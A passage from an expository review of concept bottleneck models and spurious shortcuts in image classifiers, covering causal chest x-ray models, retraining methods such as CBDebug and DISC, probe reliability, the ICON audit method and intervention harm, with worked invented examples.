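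Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that such models don't account for how much of a decision comes from outside the concepts. In their design, developers list the permitted links between concepts and classes, and any other information must go through a separate channel that developers can switch off. They tested it on photographs of clothing with eight broad concepts such as "tops", which can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy. A standard CBM reached 91.2%, so its concept scores must have leaked extra information about the classes. When the researchers removed the separate channel and kept only the permitted links to the classes, accuracy was 57.3% and measured leakage was zero. Restricting only the links among the concepts left accuracy at 90.3%.

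Restricting which concepts reach which class can therefore stop leakage, though here it lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points. The separate channel restored accuracy to 92.4%. Kalampalikis and colleagues switch that channel off at random during training so that the model learns to use the concepts where it can.

### Working backwards from findings to diseases

Causal graphs are awkward to use for diagnosis. The model of De Felice and colleagues discards every concept that isn't upstream of the label. In their example, it predicts breathlessness from smoking and bronchitis, and drops "x-ray anomalies". But a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from its effects, which such a model would discard.

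The same difficulty affects the model in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026), which spreads a correction from causes to effects and combines the result with the detectors' own predictions. It gained more from corrections than five other models on test images with shifted correlations, but all six performed similarly on ordinary images. Chen and Zhao assume that the label never causes a concept, which rules out a disease that produces its findings. They also assume a correct graph, a complete list of concepts and no hidden common causes, such as a hospital that admits the sickest patients and puts most of its patients on support devices.

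*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) presents XpertCausal, which reverses the direction of the links by modelling how diseases produce findings, then infers the diseases from the findings. A radiologist rated each of the 66 possible links between 11 findings and six labels as strong, weak or absent, and allowed 21. Opacities, for example, have weak links to suspected cancer, pneumonia and heart failure, while an enlarged heart has a single strong link, to heart failure. Training can change the strength of a permitted link but can't add a new one.

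Write $D$ for the set of diseases that a patient has. The probability that finding $k$ appears on the x-ray follows a "noisy-OR" rule:

$$P(k \mid D) = 1 - (1-b_k)\prod_{d \in D}(1-q_{dk}) .$$

Each disease $d$ that is present has its own chance $q_{dk}$ of producing the finding, and $b_k$ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. The finding is absent only if all of these fail to produce it. Bayes' rule then turns the findings $F$ into diagnoses:

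$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(D)\,P(F \mid D)}{\sum_{D'} P(D')\,P(F \mid D')} .$$

Six labels allow at most 64 combinations, so a computer can work out the sum exactly. Medical programs used the same reasoning by 1990, but people had to enter the findings by hand.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of patients have heart failure and 20% have pneumonia, independently of each other. Heart failure produces opacities with probability 0.5, pneumonia with probability 0.6, and other causes with probability 0.05. Heart failure produces an enlarged heart with probability 0.8, and other causes with probability 0.1. Pneumonia has no link to heart size. One patient's x-ray shows both opacities and an enlarged heart.

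| Diseases | Share of patients | Chance of opacities | Chance of enlarged heart | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0036 |
| Heart failure only | 0.08 | 0.525 | 0.82 | 0.0344 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.0112 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.0133 |

The products add up to 0.0625. Heart failure accounts for 0.0477 of this, so its probability is 76%. The probability of pneumonia is 39%, whereas given only the opacities it would be 62%. The enlarged heart has no link to pneumonia, but it lowers the probability of pneumonia by making heart failure a more likely explanation for the opacities.

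Rafferty and colleagues trained and tested XpertCausal on 40,083 chest x-rays with their reports. They compared it with a version that learned all its links from the data, a decision tree that used the same concept scores, and an ordinary network. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies.

| Model | AUROC (area under the ROC curve) | Calibration error |
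|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal, radiologist's links | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Same design, learned links | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| Decision tree on concept scores | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary network | 0.683 | 0.038 |

The version with learned links could have learned the radiologist's links, but it learned others instead, including one from a collapsed lung to an "unremarkable" x-ray, with a strength of 0.46. The labels may be part of the cause. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract both findings and diseases from the reports, and a report can call the heart unremarkable just before it describes a collapsed lung. Forbidding such links probably stopped XpertCausal from fitting coincidences of this kind.

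XpertCausal's explanations also matched the reports better when they had to be short. They list the concepts that most supported the diagnosis, whereas the decision tree lists the concepts with the highest scores. For a mass at the hilum (the root of the lung), XpertCausal gave "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum", and the decision tree gave "mass" and "opacities".

The evidence has clear limits. Rafferty and colleagues used one split of the data and report no margin of error. Their test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a correlation changes. All three concept models also shared one concept detector, with an average AUROC of 0.80, so all of XpertCausal's gains over the other two came from steps after concept scoring.

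### Why deleting a concept is not enough

Sometimes the shortcut is itself one of the model's concepts, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. This is common in CBMs that get their concepts from a language model or discover them in the training images. A user can delete the concept by setting its weight in the label predictor to zero, but *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why this often fails. Other concepts may carry some of the same information, as when the score for "gull-like body" partly responds to the sea behind the gull. A model that relied heavily on "beach" may also have learned too little about birds to classify them accurately without it.

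They show this on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. A CBM with concepts described in words had a worst-group accuracy of 25.8%, which fell to 13.9% after people deleted the concepts they considered spurious. Retraining the label predictor on the same images raised it to 33.2%, but new background concepts, including "water" and "bamboo", replaced "beach" and "forest".

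Deletion can work in other settings. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a trained network's internal activations into separate concept directions and suppresses the one that seems to carry the shortcut. This substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and celebrity faces without retraining. It may help that the method acts on the activations directly, before the network turns them into scores that can share information.

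### Mixing the shortcut into other classes

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced DISC, the forerunner of removal and retraining, for ordinary networks. DISC needs no human feedback. It starts with a bank of 224 concepts, each with 200 pictures from an image generator, and trains a CAV for each concept. It also clusters the training images within each class and combines clusters from different classes into groups. For photographs of cats and dogs, one group might contain the indoor photographs of both animals and another the outdoor ones.

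The main assumption is that a shortcut helps in some groups more than in others. Write $M_j$ for the gradient of the loss on group $j$ with respect to the weights of the network's last layer, which shows how training on that group alone would change them. With $v_i$ for the CAV of concept $i$ and $y_i$ for the class most associated with it, the concept's sensitivity is

$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}_j\Big[\big(v_i \cdot M_j^{\top}\big)_{y_i}\Big].$$

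If "bed" helps to identify cats indoors but not outdoors, its sensitivity is high. DISC then blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs, without changing their labels, so that beds no longer predict cats. It recalculates the sensitivities in every round of training. When Wu and colleagues kept them fixed, removing the main shortcuts could make the network rely more on other shortcuts.

DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.5% on photographs of cats and dogs and from 63.7% to 88.7% on Waterbirds, where it also gave extra weight to the rare groups. The hardest test was a set of skin lesion images with seven planted shortcuts, including rulers, ink and gel bubbles. The ordinary network's AUROC was 36.4%, worse than chance. DISC reached 55.1%, the best of the 13 methods compared but only slightly better than chance.

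The names that DISC gives to shortcuts can be misleading. On skin lesions, the three most sensitive concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". Wu and colleagues matched these with gel bubbles, rulers and ink, none of which were in DISC's concept bank. The match is plausible and training evidently benefited, but a dermatologist might read "stripes" as a property of the lesion. The names also depend on the CAVs, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that accurate probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany a concept.

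High variance isn't proof of a shortcut either, because a real sign of melanoma that appears in only some melanomas could also vary from group to group. Conversely, if every cat in the training data is on a bed, DISC can't tell whether the cat or the bed is spurious, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Turning objections into training weights

In Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, a user rejects the concepts they consider spurious. The method then weights each training image using the model's scores for those concepts. If the user rejects "beach", for example, each image's beach score serves as a rough label for its background.

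To find the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, which breaks any link between class and background. A classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs of class and scores from real ones. If $\eta_i$ is the probability it gives that image $i$'s pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i} .$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 birds: 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. Shuffling would give about 250 of each. With a perfect classifier, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 250/475 = 0.53, and a waterbird on land gets 250/25 = 10. Heidemann and colleagues chose similar penalties by hand for one pair of shapes, whereas this method can handle many concepts at once.

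Training can become unstable when a few images have such large weights. CBDebug therefore also alters images with low weights, which fit the shortcut, without changing their class labels. If the CBM uses image patches as concepts, CBDebug pastes in patches of a rejected concept, for example adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water. If the concepts are words, it blends in a picture of the rejected concept, as DISC does.

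Six computer science students supplied the human feedback. In the automated version, the language model GPT-3.5 classified each concept as spurious or not. The table gives AUROC for the skin lesions and worst-group accuracy for everything else.

| Concepts and data | Feedback | Original | Deleted only | Deleted, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, Waterbirds | people | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
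| Patches, cats and dogs | people | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, Waterbirds | people | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | people | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| Words, Waterbirds | automated | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| Words, cats and dogs | automated | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Words, faces | automated | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |
| Words, skin lesions | automated | 39.3% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 58.0% |

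CBDebug beat the original model and ordinary retraining in every row, but its results varied a lot from run to run. On Waterbirds with human feedback and concepts in words, the standard deviation was 16 points. Weighting without altered images did slightly better than CBDebug on the faces and on both Waterbirds tests with concepts in words. CBDebug's average accuracy on the faces fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

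People often disagreed about which concepts were spurious. Two students who reviewed the same set of patches from Waterbirds agreed 97.9% of the time, but agreement was 51.4% when the concepts were in words, and 44.8% on cats and dogs. CBDebug still helped, perhaps because it was enough to identify the most obvious backgrounds. Telling a background from part of a bird also takes no expertise. We don't know whether dermatologists would agree about concepts such as "stained" or "dotted", because only GPT-3.5 gave feedback on the skin lesions. CBDebug also treats a concept as spurious for every class or for none, so it can't reject a concept for one disease and keep it for another.

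### When the detector still reads a proxy

All these methods work best on the step from concepts to decision, and a correct rule can't fix a wrong concept score. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented skin lesions, suppose an expert builds in the true rule that a lesion needs a biopsy if it shows a pigment network or streaks. Suppose also that the pigment network detector is perfect, but the streaks detector responds only to the pigment network. The model then makes the same decisions as the crude label predictor that used the streaks score alone, and the 25 lesions with only streaks still get no biopsy.

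Once a dermatologist corrects the streaks scores, accuracy rises to 100% with the true rule but stays at 97.5% with the crude predictor. Results on the coloured digits followed the same pattern.

Retraining can't solve this problem if it leaves the detectors unchanged. No choice of weights in the label predictor could separate the 25 lesions with only streaks from healthy skin, because neither score distinguishes them. Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the label predictor in the CBMs with concepts in words. In the CBMs with patches, they retrained the whole network, and the patches of bamboo disappeared from the most active concepts. But they judged success by group accuracy and by inspecting the leading concepts, which doesn't show that each remaining score responds to what its name or picture suggests.

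Proxies are a particular problem for XpertCausal because its formula treats findings as independent once the diseases are known. If a finding is ten times as likely in patients with a disease as in those without it, seeing it multiplies the odds of the disease by ten. If the detectors for two such findings both respond to the same shadow, the model multiplies the odds by a hundred. Training can compensate by weakening the links, but this works only while the two scores rise and fall together. A proxy can also hide a disease. In the example of the patient with opacities, a false report of an enlarged heart would cut the probability of pneumonia from 62% to 39%. More generally, a model can assign concepts wrongly and still satisfy correct rules, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

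Experts can also get the links wrong. A single radiologist drew up XpertCausal's table, which links consolidation (filled air spaces) to pneumonia but not to cancer. But some lung cancers look like consolidation. In a patient with one of these cancers, the finding would count towards pneumonia and could never count directly towards cancer, however many similar cases the training data contained.

Work on causal models outside imaging suggests a more cautious approach. *Use What You Know* (2026) found that predictions got worse quickly as the share of wrongly directed links grew, but only gradually when users marked doubtful links as "unknown". A radiologist's table could also allow "unknown" entries. The data would then decide the doubtful links, while the table would still rule out a collapsed lung making an x-ray look normal.

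## Can a test tell a concept the model uses from one that is merely correlated?

Only a model's developers can build knowledge into it and retrain it. A hospital buying a finished network, or a regulator approving one, can usually only examine it. To do so, they need an audit set of images whose concepts are known, and a test that scores a concept highly only if the network's decisions depend on that concept.

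The usual tools are probes and the CAVs derived from them, which can mislead in two ways. A probe may learn a direction that represents something other than the named concept, or it may learn the right direction but the network may not use it. For example, a network that diagnoses a brain disease may encode a patient's sex without using it in the diagnosis. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) reviews experiments on language models in which probes detected properties irrelevant to the task, and others in which removing a property often left the predictions unchanged.

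### Probes that never saw the concept

*Probing the Probes* provides the most striking evidence that a probe can be accurate for the wrong reasons. The researchers studied one layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that did not. They then ran the probe on more pictures without the object until it had produced 50 false alarms. Finally, they trained a second probe to tell those false alarms from ordinary pictures without the object, so for "horse", its training pictures contained no horses.

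On new pictures, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

This proves that we can't tell what a CAV stands for from its accuracy alone. The average second probe would have passed the 70% threshold that Abid and colleagues set for their bank of concepts. But the result doesn't prove that ordinary probes get most of their accuracy from backgrounds. The false alarms came from the ordinary probe, which was trained on horses. If it mistook cows for horses, the second probe may have learned to detect four legs and a brown coat, which are part of what a horse looks like. Selecting images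 this way also makes the two probes' directions more similar.

A separate test measured the role of backgrounds directly by replacing each test picture's background with a random picture that did not contain the object.

| How the researchers obtained the direction | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary probe, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% |
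| Difference between average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Probe trained on outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Probe trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the ordinary probe lost most of its advantage over chance. The edited pictures look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop, but probes trained on outlines lost much less on the same pictures. Maps of the influential regions showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners, possibly by detecting sky there.

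The directions still had some meaning. A small step in the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. An ordinary CAV therefore seems to mix the concept with its usual surroundings, and its accuracy doesn't show how much of each it contains.

### Concepts that share a direction

A probe can also pick up a neighbouring concept, a problem known as concept entanglement. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem and gives recommendations for using CAVs. Rane and colleagues describe an example from celebrity photographs, where neckties and beards both appear almost only on men. The CAVs for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction. When researchers pushed an image generator along the "necktie" direction, it also added facial hair such as a moustache.

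As shown earlier, two correlated concepts can receive the same TCAV score even if the model uses only one of them. Researchers can separate the concepts' directions after training, but only for concepts they thought to include. Nicolson and colleagues also found that a concept's score can be inconsistent between neighbouring layers of the same network, so the result of an audit may depend on which layer the examiner picks.

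### What it means to use a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) offer a definition in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. The causal concept effect is the average change in a model's output $f(x)$ when someone adds the concept $C$ to the image, compared with removing it:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid \mathrm{do}(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid \mathrm{do}(C=0)\big] .$$

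The "do" stands for an intervention, which means changing the concept in an image and leaving the rest of the image unchanged, instead of choosing images that already have the concept.

In the example of 1,000 invented skin lesions, the model recommends a biopsy whenever its streaks score is high, but that score responds only to pigment network. The model recommends a biopsy for 475 of the 500 lesions with streaks and for 25 of the 500 without, a difference in rates of 0.90. Yet the causal effect of pigment network is 1 and that of streaks is 0, because drawing streaks on a lesion would never change the recommendation.

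Changing one concept in an image without changing others is difficult. Where Goyal and colleagues couldn't intervene directly, they used an image generator. But a generator that learned from images in which two concepts are correlated may change both at once, as happened with the necktie and the moustache. Direct measurement therefore works best when researchers create the images themselves or can paste an object in and remove it. For most medical concepts, they have to estimate the concept's effect from unaltered images.

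### Dividing up what a layer encodes

Rane and colleagues propose ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) to tell concepts a model uses from those that are merely correlated. While probes test whether a concept can be read from a layer, ICON measures how much of the variation in the layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome (the true label).

Let $H$ be a table of activations with one row per audit image and one column per neuron. Let $C'$ be a matching table with one column per concept and one for the outcome. ICON first puts all the columns on the same scale. It then uses partial least squares, a standard statistical method, to find weights $u$ for the neurons and $v$ for the concepts, each of length 1, that maximise

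$$\mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\; C'v) .$$

This gives a blend of neurons and a blend of concepts that vary together as much as possible. ICON subtracts from each table the part its blend accounts for, then searches the remainder for another pair. It stops when a new pair adds less than 1% to the measured association. The blends of neurons are uncorrelated with one another, so the variances they account for can be added.

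The next step divides the credit. For each blend of neurons, ICON ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in the matching blend and enters them into a regression one at a time, starting with the largest. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the concepts already entered. Write $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ for the variance that concept $k$ adds in blend $i$, and $\gamma_i$ for the strength with which that blend appears in each neuron. The importance of the concept is

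$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_i \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \, \Delta SS_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)} .$$

The shares of the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder add up to 1, so layers can be compared. A large remainder is a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete or that the layer encodes some of them in a way a linear method can't capture.

This example uses one invented neuron and leaves out the outcome. The neuron responds to pigment network, with a correlation of 0.8, and does not respond to streaks. If the two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, pigment network alone explains 64% of the neuron's variance and streaks alone explains 52%, so testing one concept at a time makes both look important. ICON enters pigment network first and assigns it 64%, which leaves nothing for streaks. Another standard measure, partial $R^2$, counts only the variance that no other concept can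 explain, so it assigns pigment network just 12%.

But suppose the neuron responds equally to both concepts, and that they explain the same 64% together and 61% each on their own. ICON then gives 61% to whichever comes out slightly ahead and 3% to the other. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that data can't determine how to assign the shared variance, and say they chose this rule to reduce false alarms. As a result, a concept the network uses can score close to zero if a strongly correlated concept or the outcome is ahead of it.

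### Tests with a known answer

Rane and colleagues first tried ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes. They defined 100 concepts, of which 15 affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. The simulation let the researchers calculate how much of each layer's variance would follow from intervening on each concept. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven other methods, including probes, two kinds of CAV and partial $R^2$. The table gives the share of importance that the methods assigned to the wrong concepts.

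| Layer | ICON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 34% | 52% |
| One before the output | 22% | 39% |
| Output | 15% | 14% |

As the correlation between an unimportant concept and an important one rose from 0 to 0.6, the probes' score for the unimportant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of 1.2 at most. ICON's accuracy levelled off at about 250 audit images, while partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 to match it in the layer before the output. Needing fewer images matters in medicine, where annotated images are scarce.

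The comparison favours ICON somewhat, because the true importance was a share of variance, which probes and CAVs aren't designed to measure. The simulated correlations between concepts also went no higher than 0.6, well below the 0.9 in the invented lesions.

The second test used real photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues pasted the view through a microscope lens onto 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. They audited all ten networks on the same images, in which the lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. The share of the output's explained variance that ICON attributed to the lens rose from about 0% to 43%. The accuracy each network gained from the lens also rose, up to 7.0 percentage points. In the two networks shown in detail, roughly 80% or more of the variance in the hidden layers and about half of the variance at the output remained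 unexplained.

They then checked for false alarms by auditing the clean network, which was trained on images without the lens, on nine sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% on every set, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. The lens did appear in the clean network's early layers, as expected, because it was in the images. It faded in later layers, whereas in a network trained to use the lens it remained prominent up to the output.

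In another check, Rane and colleagues added a timestamp to images that already had the lens, then audited a network that relied on the lens. No network had seen the timestamp in training. ICON's share for the timestamp again stayed below 1%, while the ordinary TCAV score varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets.

These results are impressive, but they mostly show that ICON avoids false alarms. Its rule for shared variance helps, because when a lens nearly always accompanies melanoma, the rule assigns the variance they share to the outcome. The same rule could hide a real shortcut. Testing for that would require auditing a network that relies on the lens, using images in which lens and melanoma nearly always coincide. Rane and colleagues looked for the lens in such networks only at a correlation of 0.30. They also assumed that the clean network, which had never seen a lens, ignored it.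 Networks can react to unfamiliar objects, so it would have been better to paste the lens into test images and see whether the output changed.

### Two questions about brain scans

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks for which nobody knew which concepts the networks used. The audits relied on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and covered 30 concepts, including income, blood pressure and the position of the scanner table.

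The first network distinguished middle-aged and older binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ICON, sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and binge drinking itself explained almost nothing once sex was accounted for. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking highly too. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which removed two thirds of the advantage over guessing. This fits ICON's result much better than the probe's, although the evidence is indirect because retraining produces a different network.

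The other network estimated people's ages, with an average error of 2.9 years. Researchers hope that the gap between this "brain age" and a person's real age can reveal disease, which would be less plausible if the estimate depended on scanner settings or income. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined. The probe ranked age first, then employment status, then sex.

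Two further checks covered the eight concepts that either method had ranked in its top five. One tested whether the estimate still varied with a concept once age and the other seven concepts were known. It did for three: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often people drank alcohol. These were ICON's top three after age. The estimate showed no significant dependence on employment status, sex or household income, which only the probe had ranked in its top five.

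The other check chose participants so that a concept was no longer related to age. If the network had used that concept as a stand-in for age, its error should have risen, but it did not change significantly for any of the six concepts tested. Employment status, the probe's leading candidate, was too closely tied to age to be tested this way because the youngest groups included no retired people.

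In the brain-age result, age and the listed concepts together left about 22% of the output's variance unexplained. This matters for medicine because the difference between brain age and real age depends mainly on that remainder, and ICON can't identify what is in it. It could be early disease, ordinary error or a shortcut nobody listed.

### When nobody has named the shortcut

ICON can score only the concepts on its list. Other methods have the same limitation. When Abid and colleagues left "snow" out of their concept bank, their method returned "mountain" instead. In practice, an examiner rarely knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using x-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

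They planted one of three signals in a single class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand x-rays, for example, they added the tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called a network spurious if this moved more than 85% of the images into the class with the planted signal, and normal if no signal moved more than 10% into any class. Because this test intervenes on the image, it establishes what each network depends on without relying on an explanation.

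TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the examiner tested for them by name, but it detected the blur poorly even then. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of spurious and normal networks. An examiner who doesn't think of the tag would therefore see nothing unusual. Heat maps had the further problem of tending to highlight the tag even in networks that did not use it. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms.

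Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge networks that recognise dog breeds. They told only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
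|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning about possible spurious signals, people who saw an explanation were more hesitant about the spurious network than people who saw none, but no group clearly rejected it. Only people who had been warned and also saw TCAV scores clearly rejected it. Concept scores therefore helped people confirm a suspicion they already had, but didn't create one. The participants were judging dog breeds, so a radiologist might do better with x-rays, where hospital tags are a familiar problem.

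Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain signs of a shortcut that people can't see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to decide from a single explanation whether one of the remaining networks was spurious. An ideal classifier's average loss, in bits, would be

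$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_{\text{spurious}},\, P_{\text{clean}}\big) ,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, with 50% meaning that the classifier found no useful information. The ranges cover the three signals they planted: a small square, a stripe and noise.

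| Explanation | Flat shapes | Shapes in 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Most influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept scores | 71–74% | 57–72% |

In the 3D scenes, heat maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even for images from unaffected classes that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. For the same kind of image, detection from concept scores was only 56% to 65% accurate across the two datasets. One reason may be that a few concept scores hold much less information than a whole heat map.

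The reply shows that the information exists, but it doesn't give an examiner a way to use it. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect. A hospital with one finished network has no such collection, and it would need to know the shortcut already to build one. A classifier trained on many different shortcuts might recognise a new one, but Cardozo and colleagues did not try this.

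### Erasing concepts and tracing circuits

Two approaches from 2026 intervene inside the network instead of analysing its activations from outside. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from the activations and check whether the decision changes. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the decision when all others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the decision. For a picture of a ship, "harbour" alone might be enough to preserve the decision.

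Checking every combination of 200 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network's output away from its original decision. This lets them check a candidate set with a single run. They offer some experimental support for the assumption, but restoring a concept that counts against the decision could violate it.

One erasure method has an advantage over TCAV for correlated concepts. It sets the erased concept's score to zero and keeps the other scores fixed. To erase "streaks" while holding "pigment network" constant, it changes the activations along the part of the streaks direction that doesn't overlap with the pigment network direction. If the model ignores that part, the decision stays the same, and the method correctly finds that streaks alone weren't necessary. This works only if "pigment network" is on the list of concepts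 and its direction is correct.

The directions come from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, so nobody has to label any pictures. But the most common explanations for satellite images of farmland included "fairy" and "coal", and one of the most common for photographs of ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The direction called "sausage" probably stands for something other than sausages. Erasure can show that a decision depends on a direction, but it can't show that the direction is named correctly.

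Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, break down the computations of vision transformers, a common type of image network, into thousands of features without starting from a list of concepts. Each feature is active only occasionally. They then draw a "concept circuit", a graph of how features in earlier layers influence features in later ones. The strength of each link depends on the learned weights between two features and on how often they are active together.

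To check the circuits, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten features most strongly linked to a class with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they chose the ten features only by how often the features were active together, accuracy fell to 50%, and replacing random features did not lower it. Features that only occur together mattered much less than features that are also connected through the weights. The contrast was smaller in DINO, a network trained without labels, where accuracy fell from 76% to 62% with the full method and to 72% with co-occurrence alone.

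Chen and colleagues also use the circuits to search for shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. They don't have to guess which shortcuts to look for, but someone still has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. If those images all show a pigment network with streaks, the name may again be wrong.

### What would settle the question

To test any of these methods convincingly, researchers would need to plant a shortcut, edit images to confirm that the network relies on it, and then check whether the method finds it. Adebayo and colleagues came close, but they tried only one concept-based method, TCAV. Rane and colleagues compared several, but their examiners' list always included the planted artefact.

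A fuller test would train pairs of networks that differ only in whether the shortcut was in their training data. It would audit each pair on images in which the correlation ranges from zero to almost one, include the shortcut on the concept list in only some of the audits, and count missed shortcuts as carefully as false alarms. This needs no new technology, and it would show whether ICON achieves its low false-alarm rate by missing real shortcuts.

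Planted lenses and tags are easy to test because anyone can paste them in and remove them. An enlarged heart is harder because an editor would have to change the heart's size without changing anything else that usually goes with it, and a radiologist would have to confirm that the result looked like a real x-ray. Where that isn't possible, the best substitute is an audit set with plenty of images in which one concept appears without the other. An examiner with a small annotation budget would do better to look for more of those images than to label another thousand typical ones.

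## Does correcting a concept repair the decision?

An audit examines a model before anyone relies on it. Once a CBM is in use, the main safeguard is that a person can correct its concept scores. This helps a patient only if correcting a score to its true value improves the decision, or at least doesn't make it worse.

Verghese and colleagues call the opposite outcome intervention harm. They define it for hybrid CBMs, whose label predictor $f$ receives unnamed activations $z$ as well as the concept scores $\hat c$. Suppose a person replaces the scores of a set of concepts $S$ with their true values, giving $\hat c^{(S)}$, while $z$ stays the same. The harm is the change in average loss:

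$$\eta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(\hat c^{(S)}, z))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(\hat c, z))\big] .$$

If $\eta(S)$ is positive, the corrections made the predictions worse. Endpoint harm is the value of $\eta(S)$ after the person has corrected every concept, and partial harm is its value after only some corrections. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few doctors will check dozens of concepts on every image.

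Because $\eta$ is an average, it can hide harm to individual patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented skin lesions, correcting every streaks score fixed 25 wrong decisions and made 25 correct ones wrong. If the loss counts wrong decisions, $\eta$ is zero and the corrections count as safe.

### How a true correction can ruin a right decision

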